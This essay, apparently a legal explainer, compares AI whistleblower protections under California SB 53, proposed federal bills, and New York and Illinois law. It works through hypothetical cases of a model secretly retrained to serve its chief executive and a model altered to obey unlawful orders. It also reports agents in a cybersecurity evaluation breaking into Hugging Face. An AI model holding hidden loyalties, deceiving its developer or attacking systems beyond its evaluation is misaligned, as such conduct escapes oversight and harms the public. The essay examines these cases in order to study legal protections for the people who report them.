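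Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting a workplace notice or by writing to them once a year. Large developers must also run an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously and receive monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, but if an employee accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company need not share the report with that person. The company engineer should therefore name the executives who approved the extra run, because a report that described only "a run outside the normal review" would go to every officer and director, possibly including the people responsible.

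The Institute for Law & AI identifies a weakness in the internal channel. A covered employee needs only good faith to use it, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion may therefore have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company works out who they are and dismisses them.

SB 53 uses the same burden of proof as Section 1102.5, which favours employees. A dismissed employee can also ask a court for an immediate order against the retaliation, and needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could matter more to an AI employee than compensation years later, because it could keep them in the job while the case continues. It would not stop the company from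 dismissing someone for unrelated misconduct.

SB 53 allows a court to award legal fees but does not mention back pay or damages, and Luskin expects this omission to cause further litigation. She also notes that the law permits arbitration agreements. Employees can still claim remedies under other California laws, since SB 53 adds to them. The state's penalty for retaliation remains at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer.

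### Two tiers of protection

Section 1102.5 protects employees who report a violation of any law, so it protects every employee of a frontier developer who reports a violation of SB 53. Only covered employees are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

The Institute for Law & AI considers the first of these the law's main achievement. Before 2026, a large frontier developer that ignored its published safety plan broke no AI statute. It now faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and an accountant or recruiter at the company who learns of the violation is protected if they report it.

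The second tier attracts more attention because it protects people who warn about something lawful. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he knew of no earlier law that did this. The Public Press replied that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways and California's law on health care have protected reports of lawful hazards for years, and that all of them also cover contractors.

A fired employee outside the second tier, such as a data engineer, could still invoke the court-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy, and claim that SB 53 establishes a policy in favour of warnings about AI catastrophes. The company would answer that the legislature considered protecting data engineers and deliberately left them out.

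### The company case

The company engineer is probably a covered employee of a large frontier developer. The main difficulty is the content of the report, because a model that plays down criticism of the chief executive does not threaten 50 lives or a billion dollars' worth of property.

The engineer could argue that it might do so later, if the same loyalty passed into models that ministries and armies used and the chief executive then tried to take control of the country. If he succeeded without bloodshed or destruction, there would still be no catastrophic risk under the law, because losing a democracy is not a listed harm. If people died, the engineer would have to show that the model had acted in one of the listed ways. Helping someone plan a coup is not one of them, because expert assistance counts only when it concerns weapons of mass destruction.

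Crimes that a model commits count only when no human meaningfully oversees them. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this excludes any attack, murder or theft that a person directs a model to carry out, whatever its scale. This limit is a problem in cases of loyalty retraining, which is meant to make a model do what a particular person wants. The more reliably the model follows the chief executive's orders, the harder it is to argue that nobody was overseeing it.

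The engineer's best argument about danger would rely on the phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that works for a ministry while secretly serving someone else has, in a sense, escaped the ministry's control. The company would reply that the phrase refers to an AI that breaks free of people altogether. Even if a court accepted the engineer's reading, the danger would have to be foreseeable, specific and substantial, and several major things would have to happen before a biased chatbot led to an armed coup. The argument will probably fail unless the engineer has evidence of plans for violence.

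A violation of the company's safety framework is a much more promising subject for a report. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The extra training run changed the weights inside the company before release. Whether that change was unauthorised depends on whose approval the framework requires. If the security team must approve every change to the weights, and two executives bypassed that team, the engineer has good grounds to report a violation. But the change was authorised if the framework lets senior executives approve any run.

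The company could argue that the framework covers only catastrophic risks, not a training run that affected the model's opinion of one man. That argument would be more convincing if the company had checked what else the run changed. A security rule would also provide little protection if it exempted modifications that looked harmless after the fact.

But the company writes the framework itself. The law requires it to describe its approach to ten subjects but sets few standards for the content, so employees of a company with vague procedures have less to report. The company can also weaken the framework, although it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If it loosened its rules on training runs shortly before a release without explaining why, that would be a useful clue.

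The third route is the ban on false statements. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large one also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. The company's promise that its model favours nobody concerns neither subject, so breaking it does not violate SB 53. The engineer would still need the consumer-deception argument for that promise.

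The documents that accompany a release may be more useful. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If the company tested the model, carried out the extra run and then published the old results as if they described the released version, the summary was probably misleading. The law excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The employee who wrote the summary may not have known about the run, but the two executives did, and SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts.

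The engineer would therefore be safest reporting to the attorney general or a manager and focusing on the run that bypassed the framework and any published statement that the run made false. The report would mention the model's secret loyalty to the chief executive mainly as evidence of why the executives avoided the review. An employee who led with that loyalty, the most alarming fact, could have less protection.

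### The contractor case

SB 53 no longer covers contractors, but this does not exclude the engineer in the contractor case, who is employed by a private AI company with a government contract. Section 1107.1 could apply if the engineer works in California and deals with serious risks, although two other provisions cause problems.

First, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Luskin objects that lawful activity can be extremely dangerous, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which harmed many people. This engineer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the altered model obeys plainly unlawful orders. But the agency would say that it has only bought a more obedient tool and that nobody has yet given the model an unlawful order. The engineer would have to show reasonable cause to believe that someone will, and that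 the result could kill more than 50 people in one of the listed ways.

The second is that SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the work order requires the company to remove the refusal, California probably could not punish the company for violating its framework by following the order. The contract's secrecy terms would also override any right to tell the state attorney general about classified work. SB 1047 had a similar exception for federal contracts, but only for its safety duties, not its whistleblower section.

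A report to a cleared federal official, such as the agency's inspector general, might not conflict with the contract, and SB 53 permits reports to a "federal authority". If the company then retaliated, SB 53 could give the engineer a claim against it. The law could not restore a security clearance or excuse a disclosure to the wrong person, because federal law governs both. SB 53 does not protect the official in the government case, because it regulates private developers.

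### Whether the protection is illusory

Critics argue that SB 53 leads most AI employees to think they are protected when they are not. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press it was concerned about the narrower definition. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. Luskin thinks the vague definitions will lead to so much litigation that the law will be "all but unusable".

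The Institute for Law & AI similarly points out that a developer could ignore a risk of 49 deaths and its employees would have no protected way to warn the government, unless the risk also involved a violation of law. Warning about a model that threatened hundreds of people through separate events might not be protected either, because the harm must come from a single incident. Other states' laws on dangerous practices set no such minimum, and New York's can cover a serious threat to one person.

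A covered employee may report a danger before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press reported that most protected reports must concern injuries or deaths that have already happened, but this confuses two definitions. The list of critical safety incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Rosenberg's crystal ball remark is also an exaggeration, since the employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof. But few people will risk a career on whether a reasonable estimate is 40 deaths or 60, so the threshold may silence them even if a court would have read it generously.

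Gandhi defended the narrower protection by arguing that if too many people could claim it, more of them would use it unfairly against the companies, which also had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. This concern is reasonable for disclosures to the public, but it is a much weaker reason to exclude contractors from SB 53, which only covers disclosures to government authorities or people inside the company. Contractors also often test models for dangerous behaviour, so the law leaves out people who are likely to notice a missing safeguard.

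A better defence is that covered employees are best able to judge these risks, so their reports should be more accurate. The experiments on hidden loyalties give this some support, since even expert auditors accused harmless models. But the reasonable-cause test could also provide that accuracy, since it already filters out careless accusations by anyone.

For loyalty retraining, the critics are right that the second tier would protect very few of the people who might discover it, but they underrate the first tier. An employee in any job who can identify a broken promise in the company's published framework has a violation to report. Before 2026, that employee would have had to argue that the company had deceived consumers or committed fraud.

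### Since January 2026

At first the law may have covered very few companies. On January 26, 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is probably outdated, because developers have since released much more powerful models. It also relied on public estimates of computing power, so an employee might know that a company had crossed the threshold before outsiders did.

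The first prominent test of SB 53's definitions came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack and that Wiener called this a mistake. The definitions help to explain why the law did not apply. A company must report unauthorised access to weights or loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and other harm only if it reaches the catastrophic threshold. A model's deception of its developer need not cause injury to be reportable, but it must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

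Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the first autonomous cyberattack, a covered employee could still have warned the attorney general that the next one might cause a billion dollars of damage, because such attacks are among the kinds of conduct the law lists. A colleague outside the safety and security teams would have needed a violation to report, such as the company's failure to follow its framework.

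The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16, 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. If SB 53 did not cover the attack, most of that case must depend on other laws. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for violations of SB 53's transparency rules, so an employee who reports that a company violated its framework cannot force the state to act.

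The public knows little about how employees are using the law, because their reports are exempt from public-records requests. Beginning on January 1, 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual anonymised, aggregated summary of the reports it has reviewed. The summary should show whether employees are using the channel, though probably not whether anyone has reported a secret loyalty. A lawsuit would reveal more, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 could lead to one.

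Officials are still making basic decisions about the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists as open questions which companies such laws should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort through information about incidents. The level of detail matters to whistleblowers because a precise framework gives them a definite rule to point to. California's Department of Technology must also recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its task does not include the definition of a covered employee.

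Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53. By mid-September 2026, Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. In December, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that lawmakers wanted to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The company engineer could find it more useful to report to an auditor with access to the training records than to a distant official, if the law also protected that disclosure.

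## Federal bills, 2025 to 2026

SB 53 applies only in California, and when employees warn about a danger that breaks no rule, it protects only a small group of them. When Newsom signed it, Congress already had a bill that would go further on both points. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a House version. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley argued that too many people working in AI feel unable to speak up, and 22 groups wrote in support of the bill. An amendment to the annual defence bill and a draft national law on AI, both from June 2026, copy much of it.

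### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It would apply to any business that pays them, of any size, whether or not it develops AI. Both an engineer at OpenAI and a nurse who reported a hospital's faulty diagnostic system could use it.

Whistleblowers could report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means, such as poor protection of a leading model's weights. An AI violation is any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

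Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe protection for warnings about danger as the bill's defining feature, because many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. But someone must also have failed to respond appropriately to the danger. An engineer who found a serious flaw on Monday and told a regulator on Tuesday might have no failure to report yet. A court would probably be more receptive if managers had known about the flaw for weeks, or had caused it.

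Employees would be protected when they report to the U.S. Attorney General, the appropriate regulatory official, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could report to a supervisor or anyone with the authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. They would need only a reasonable belief that the misconduct occurred. The list does not include journalists or independent researchers. It may also exclude the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one of the few bodies able to test a model for a secret loyalty, because the center issues voluntary guidance and a company could argue that it is not a regulatory agency.

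An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, under procedures taken from a law for aviation workers. The burden of proof would favour employees, much as it does in California. The department would have to notify everyone named in the complaint, so a chief executive who was named would learn of it. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court and ask for a jury.

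The AI bill generally gives an employee six years to sue, but the employee must first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. The deadline for that complaint is 90 days, set by the aviation law whose procedures the bill borrows. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows the same procedures but extends the deadline to 180 days, which the AI bill does not do. An employee who knew only about the six-year limit could therefore lose the claim by waiting until the fourth month to file the complaint.

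An employee who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The doubled back pay may be worth less than it sounds, because courts normally subtract what the person earned elsewhere in the meantime, and a good AI engineer may find another well-paid job within weeks. Lost equity could be a much larger sum. The bill doesn't mention equity, but it forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", so a company that barred a former employee from share sales for reporting to Congress would probably be violating it.

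Under the bill, employees could not sign these rights away, and a company could not force them into arbitration before they sought relief. It would therefore have overridden the waiver and the arbitration clause in OpenAI's old exit release, but not the release's ban on public criticism, because the bill protects only reports to the recipients it lists.

### The defence amendment and the Great American AI Act

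Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so the sponsors of stalled bills often try to attach them to it. Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed amendment 6115 to the 2027 defence bill on June 24, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to those in the 2025 bill and consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also praise it for adding contractors, though this probably changes little because the 2025 bill already covers independent contractors.

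Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the other proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), on June 4. The 269-page discussion draft covers topics ranging from safety audits to liquid cooling for data centres. Its whistleblower section protects the same people as Grassley's bill, for reports to the same recipients, with the same remedies.

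The draft's definition of an AI violation is much narrower, though. It covers only breaches of federal law and drops security vulnerabilities as a separate category. The narrowing is surprising because Obernolte had sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill.

The draft may restore some of what it leaves out by also protecting "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. One of them covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so a court could conclude that private employees may report such dangers too. A company would answer that those paragraphs apply only to federal staff. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a sponsor, supports the company's reading because it mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law. The sponsors could settle the question by adding one sentence to the draft.

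| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Amendment 6115 | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and independent contractors of any business | Nearly the same | The same |
| What they may report | Breaches of federal law connected with AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI | Nearly the same, including dangers that break no law | Breaches of federal law connected with AI; perhaps dangers to public health or safety |
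| To whom | Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and internal investigators | Nearly the same | The same |
| Remedy | Complaint to the Department of Labor, then federal court; reinstatement, double back pay and other compensation; no forced arbitration | Nearly the same | The same |

The draft would, however, create new federal rules whose violations employees could report. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, as under SB 53. Developers would also have to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

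The draft's definition of such an incident is broader than California's. It includes any unauthorised modification of a model's weights and any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", even if nobody is hurt. Secret loyalty retraining could count as the first, and a removed safeguard might count as the second. If so, a company that concealed either would break federal law by failing to report it, and an employee who revealed the violation would be protected.

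### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

Congress took this phrase from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak up.

Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep the capital's parks and parkways safe, and she lost her job the following year. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, the federal appeals court that hears such cases said in 2008 that judges should consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is when deciding whether a warning about danger qualifies for whistleblower protection. A warning does not qualify if the danger would arise only in speculative or improbable circumstances. In 2010 the court held that some of her statements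 did qualify, including one that accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four.

Chambers could name a road, a staffing level and a harm that was already happening, but AI warnings are seldom so concrete. A court would probably apply the same test to the AI bill, because when Congress borrows a phrase, it generally intends the phrase to keep its established meaning. However, the bill adds danger to national security and does not define it.

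The court treated likelihood and timing as evidence that a danger is specific, and the seriousness of the harm as evidence that the danger is substantial. This distinction could be a problem for people who warn about a seizure of power, because an illegal takeover of the country is among the most serious harms, but its seriousness doesn't help show that the danger is specific.

A chatbot retrained to shield its maker's chief executive from criticism certainly misleads people now, but that is not a danger to public safety. The retraining could contribute to a coup only if the loyalty passed into later models, the government relied on those models, and the chief executive attempted a coup. If each of these had a one-in-five chance, the chance of all three would be less than 1 percent, and a judge could reasonably call that risk speculative.

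The same retraining might count as a substantial and specific danger if the Defense Department already uses the model to summarise intelligence or plan operations, but not if the company sells only to consumers. A model that secretly serves a private citizen while doing military work is a danger to national security even before anybody attempts a coup, much as an analyst with an undisclosed second employer would be. The employee could also identify the model, the agency and the beneficiary, which makes the warning specific.

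If a company removes a safeguard and releases a model that will help anyone plan an illegal seizure of power, the danger may be hard to establish because most users have no means of carrying out the plan. It is far easier to establish if the company made that version for one official who commands armed forces and asked for it.

### The company case

For the company engineer, the danger argument is risky unless the government uses the model. Grassley's bill offers a better argument because it covers any breach of federal law connected with AI, including the ban on deceptive business practices, which Sarbanes-Oxley leaves out. If the engineer reasonably believed that the company's broken promise of neutrality deceived customers, the bill would protect a report to a manager, a regulator or a senator, even if the company is not publicly traded.

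The draft Great American AI Act would protect the same report. It would also let the engineer allege a second violation if the extra training run was an unauthorised change to the weights and the company had not reported it. The two executives would very likely argue, as they could under SB 53, that they had authorised the change themselves.

The security category in Grassley's bill is less useful here because it concerns someone acquiring the technology, and the chief executive can change the model's loyalties without anyone acquiring it. The engineer could still report that the training run showed that access to the weights was poorly controlled. If two people could alter the weights without the security team noticing, someone else might be able to copy them. That report would itself be protected, and an investigator who followed it up would find the training records.

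### Confidential material in a report to Congress

Grassley's bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and it does not spell out whether employees may include trade secrets or classified material.

The engineer could combine the bill with a 2016 federal law that gives immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to officials, who probably include members of Congress. But that immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If the engineer sent a senator the training records to warn of a danger that broke no law, the company could sue for misuse of trade secrets, and it could argue in the retaliation case that the disclosure was not a lawful act. The engineer would reply that Congress could hardly invite such warnings and still let companies sue people for sending them. That reading is sensible, but a clause extending the immunity to every report the bill protects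 would be safer.

Companies also have a legitimate worry, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate. A company would have no claim against a senator who read its training methods aloud there. This is another reason for the engineer to describe the records and let a committee demand them.

The bill does not permit disclosing classified material to anyone not authorized to receive it. Members of Congress can see such material without a security clearance, but their aides generally need one, and emailing it to an ordinary congressional office would be a crime whatever the sender's motive. A report to Congress could therefore include classified facts only if it went through a route that existing law allows.

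### The contractor case

The contractor engineer works for a private company, so Grassley's bill would apply. The bill lacks SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity, and unlike a state law, it would not have to give way to a federal contract.

This engineer has a stronger case for reporting a danger than the company engineer, even though nobody has yet given the altered model an unlawful order. The engineer can name the agency that will use the model and report that the model will obey unlawful orders, so harm could follow as soon as someone gives one. A reasonable engineer could believe this was a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and that building the model as requested was not an appropriate response.

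Secrecy is still the main obstacle. The bill also restrains only whoever pays the engineer, so the agency could still suspend the engineer's clearance.

The Senate passed a separate bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, without objection on May 21, 2026, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a copy of the Senate's proceedings. It is meant to protect whistleblowers, including contractors, when a federal employee orders the reprisal, so it could help this engineer if an agency official told the company to dismiss them.

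Neither Grassley's bill nor the House draft is written for the official in the government case, because both regulate businesses.

### Gaps and objections

Sayidali and colleagues think the proposals get most things right but do not yet cover all the pressures that keep AI employees quiet. They argue that Congress could close the gaps with tools it has already used in other federal whistleblower laws.

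The SEC can pay awards to whistleblowers and fine companies whose contracts discourage reports, but Grassley's bill provides for neither. The bill would make waivers of the rights it grants unenforceable, but companies could still leave them in contracts, and employees who did not know the law might believe them. The bill also does not require companies to tell staff about their rights or set up an anonymous reporting channel, both of which SB 53 requires.

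It also does not assign anyone to investigate the report itself. The Department of Labor would decide whether the company had punished the engineer, and could do so without finding out whether the model has a secret loyalty. The House draft comes closer to solving this because it would require large developers to hire licensed outside auditors and give them access to company materials. Those auditors could test a model for a secret loyalty. But they are private organisations and are not on the draft's list of recipients, so an employee who went straight to them might have no protection.

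Employers can fairly object that "appropriately" is vague. Under Grassley's bill, an employee who lost an argument over whether a model needed more testing might claim protection for taking the dispute to the government. The requirement of a substantial and specific danger should exclude many of these disputes, though probably not all. Employers could also object that the bill is too broad, since it would apply to a small business that had only bought an AI product.

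The objection to letting employees report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress is less convincing, because Sarbanes-Oxley has protected such reports by employees of listed companies since 2002, and those companies also have trade secrets.

### The fight over state laws

In 2025 some lawmakers wanted Congress to use preemption, its power to override state law, to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected one such moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That December, in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (National Whistleblower Center and others, 2025), whistleblower groups and several individuals, including Daniel Kokotajlo, warned congressional leaders against trying again.

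The groups argued that preemption would harm whistleblowers even if it left whistleblower statutes in place. Most of those statutes protect reports of lawbreaking, so cancelling a state's AI rules would leave employees with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". Preemption would also threaten SB 53's protection for people who warn of a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. The groups supported Grassley's bill but refused to accept it in exchange for preemption.

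The draft Great American AI Act would combine a three-year limit on state AI laws with a whistleblower section that has no end date. During those three years, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe to release. The draft exempts state laws of general application, remedies under court-made law, and rules that apply once a model is in use.

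Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, should survive because it applies to every industry. It also protects reports of federal violations. An employee who could no longer report a breach of SB 53's framework rules could report a breach of the similar federal rules, keeping state protection and gaining federal protection. The groups' warning about laws that no longer exist therefore applies much less to this draft than to a moratorium that doesn't replace the state rules.

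SB 53's whistleblower section is at greater risk of preemption. California would argue that the section regulates how companies treat their staff, not how they develop models. A company would reply that it applies only to developers of the most powerful models and exists to control how those developers work. If the company won, safety staff would lose their clearest right to warn the government about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The House draft would replace that right only if courts accepted its awkward cross-reference to the law for federal employees.

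Protection created by courts could also weaken. The groups count 47 states where courts forbid dismissals that violate public policy. The draft preserves claims over such dismissals, but the employee must still show that a public policy exists, and a state AI statute that the state can no longer enforce would be poor evidence of one.

The company engineer would probably gain from the exchange, because the draft covers both the broken promise and the unauthorised change in the engineer's report. A colleague who wanted to warn about a model that was dangerous but broke no rule could be worse off than under SB 53. Adding Grassley's wording on danger to the draft would remove most of that disadvantage, but the groups would still object to giving up state AI laws.

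### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Congress has not enacted Grassley's bill. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions in May 2025. More than a year later, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the Senate and House versions only as introduced.

Amendment 6115 came too late for the Senate committee that writes the defence bill, which had released its approved text on June 16 (Siegel, 2026, *Senate releases NDAA with permitting amendment*), eight days before Grassley and Coons filed the amendment. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", meaning the full Senate could consider it but nobody had called it up. By mid-October, the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate version was still the committee's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House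 and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). As of early December, the amendment is not known to have entered a final defence bill, though negotiators from the two chambers could still add it to a compromise text.

The Great American AI Act began as a draft for public comment, with a formal introduction promised for later (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups quickly opposed it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Roll Call noted that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism over the three-year preemption. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House, or even to get out of committee. In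 August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the members who had helped to release the draft, was seeking a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic sponsor of Grassley's bill, had been negotiating a broader AI safety bill. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported in late September that the talks were at a standstill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and in September it made a voluntary agreement with the industry instead.

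Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will then take over the majority. Grassley's bill should still have support after the change, because it had equal numbers of sponsors from each party and imposes no safety rules on companies. Preemption may become harder to pass, since leading House Democrats opposed the Obernolte and Trahan draft. President Trump could still veto any bill the new Congress passes.

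The new majority could help whistleblowers even if it passes no bills. The party that controls a chamber chairs its committees and usually decides when they demand documents. From January, a committee led by the president's opponents could receive the reports to Congress that Sarbanes-Oxley already protects. It might also be more willing to investigate a company the White House regards as a partner.

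## New York, Illinois and Europe

Because the federal bills have stalled, protection for AI employees outside California depends largely on where they work. Unlike California's general statute, New York and Illinois law already protects employees in any industry who warn of a serious danger that breaks no law. Both states have also passed laws on frontier AI that take effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since August 2026, and it sometimes protects people who go to the press.

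### New York Labor Law 740

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, bars employers from punishing an employee for telling a supervisor or a public body about a practice that the employee reasonably believes breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the employee's job to involve assessing risk. Until January 2022, it protected only reports of actual violations, and outside health care the violation also had to endanger the public.

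Former employees and individual contractors have the same protection. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's general statute does not cover individual contractors.

Under New York's law, public bodies include Congress, state legislatures, their individual members and staff, courts, prosecutors and government agencies at every level. An email to a senator's aide, which has doubtful protection under California's general statute, would therefore count as a disclosure to a public body in New York, but a call to a journalist would not.

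Unlike California, New York requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem, before they go to a public body. That could warn the people responsible for a secret retraining. Employees may skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that a supervisor would destroy evidence or hide the practice, or that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

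An employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay and, for wilful retaliation, punitive damages. The employer has a defence if it acted for other reasons, and Section 740 does not require it to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, as California law does. If the employee's claim had no basis, the court can order the employee to pay the employer's legal fees.

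### What the RAISE Act adds

New York's frontier AI law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendments removed a section protecting employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

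That loss is smaller than it sounds, because Section 740 already covers employees and most contractors. A more important deletion may be the original act's ban on developers releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, an employee who thought a release was reckless could have reported a violation. Now that employee will have to show a substantial and specific danger.

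The final act does give employees more violations to report. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as they do under SB 53. An employee in any job who learns that the company has broken its framework could report this under Section 740, including to the new office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency rules also help whistleblowers by making some of a company's promises legally binding.

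### Illinois

The Illinois House passed its frontier AI bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has a whistleblower section that closely follows California's, with the same definitions of a covered employee and a catastrophic risk.

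The Illinois law usefully adds a recipient for whistleblower reports that is not on California's list, the state emergency agency, which will also receive companies' incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the anonymous internal channel, with its monthly updates, as an improvement on California's SB 53, but SB 53 already requires one.

The narrow definition of a covered employee matters less in Illinois because the state has a broad general statute. Since January 2025, its *Whistleblower Act* has protected employees who tell a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about what they believe in good faith is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger. Good faith is easier to show than reasonable grounds. The same standard applies to employees who refuse to take part in something they believe is illegal, so an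 engineer who refused to carry out loyalty retraining would be better protected in Illinois than in California.

SB 315 also adds a clause to the Whistleblower Act that bans retaliation for disclosing in good faith "any violation" of the new AI law. Unusually, the clause doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that it may therefore protect disclosures to the press or the public. The Act's main clauses do specify recipients, so the omission looks meaningful, especially under the court's reasoning in the Boeing auditors' case. An employer would reply that lawmakers would have mentioned newspapers if they had meant to include them.

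Even if employees win that argument, the clause will not cover warnings about dangers that break no law, and it will not stop a company from suing over trade secrets. Employees also cannot report a breach of the duty to follow a safety framework until that duty begins on January 1, 2028. Rules against false statements about catastrophic risk apply a year earlier.

Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points out that the AI law itself gives nobody a right to sue. Employees can still sue under the Whistleblower Act for reinstatement, back pay and a $10,000 penalty payable to the employee. But that act excludes anything an employer does at the "express and specific direction or request of the federal government". If the agency in the contractor case asked the company to remove the engineer, the engineer might have no claim in Illinois.

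### The European directive

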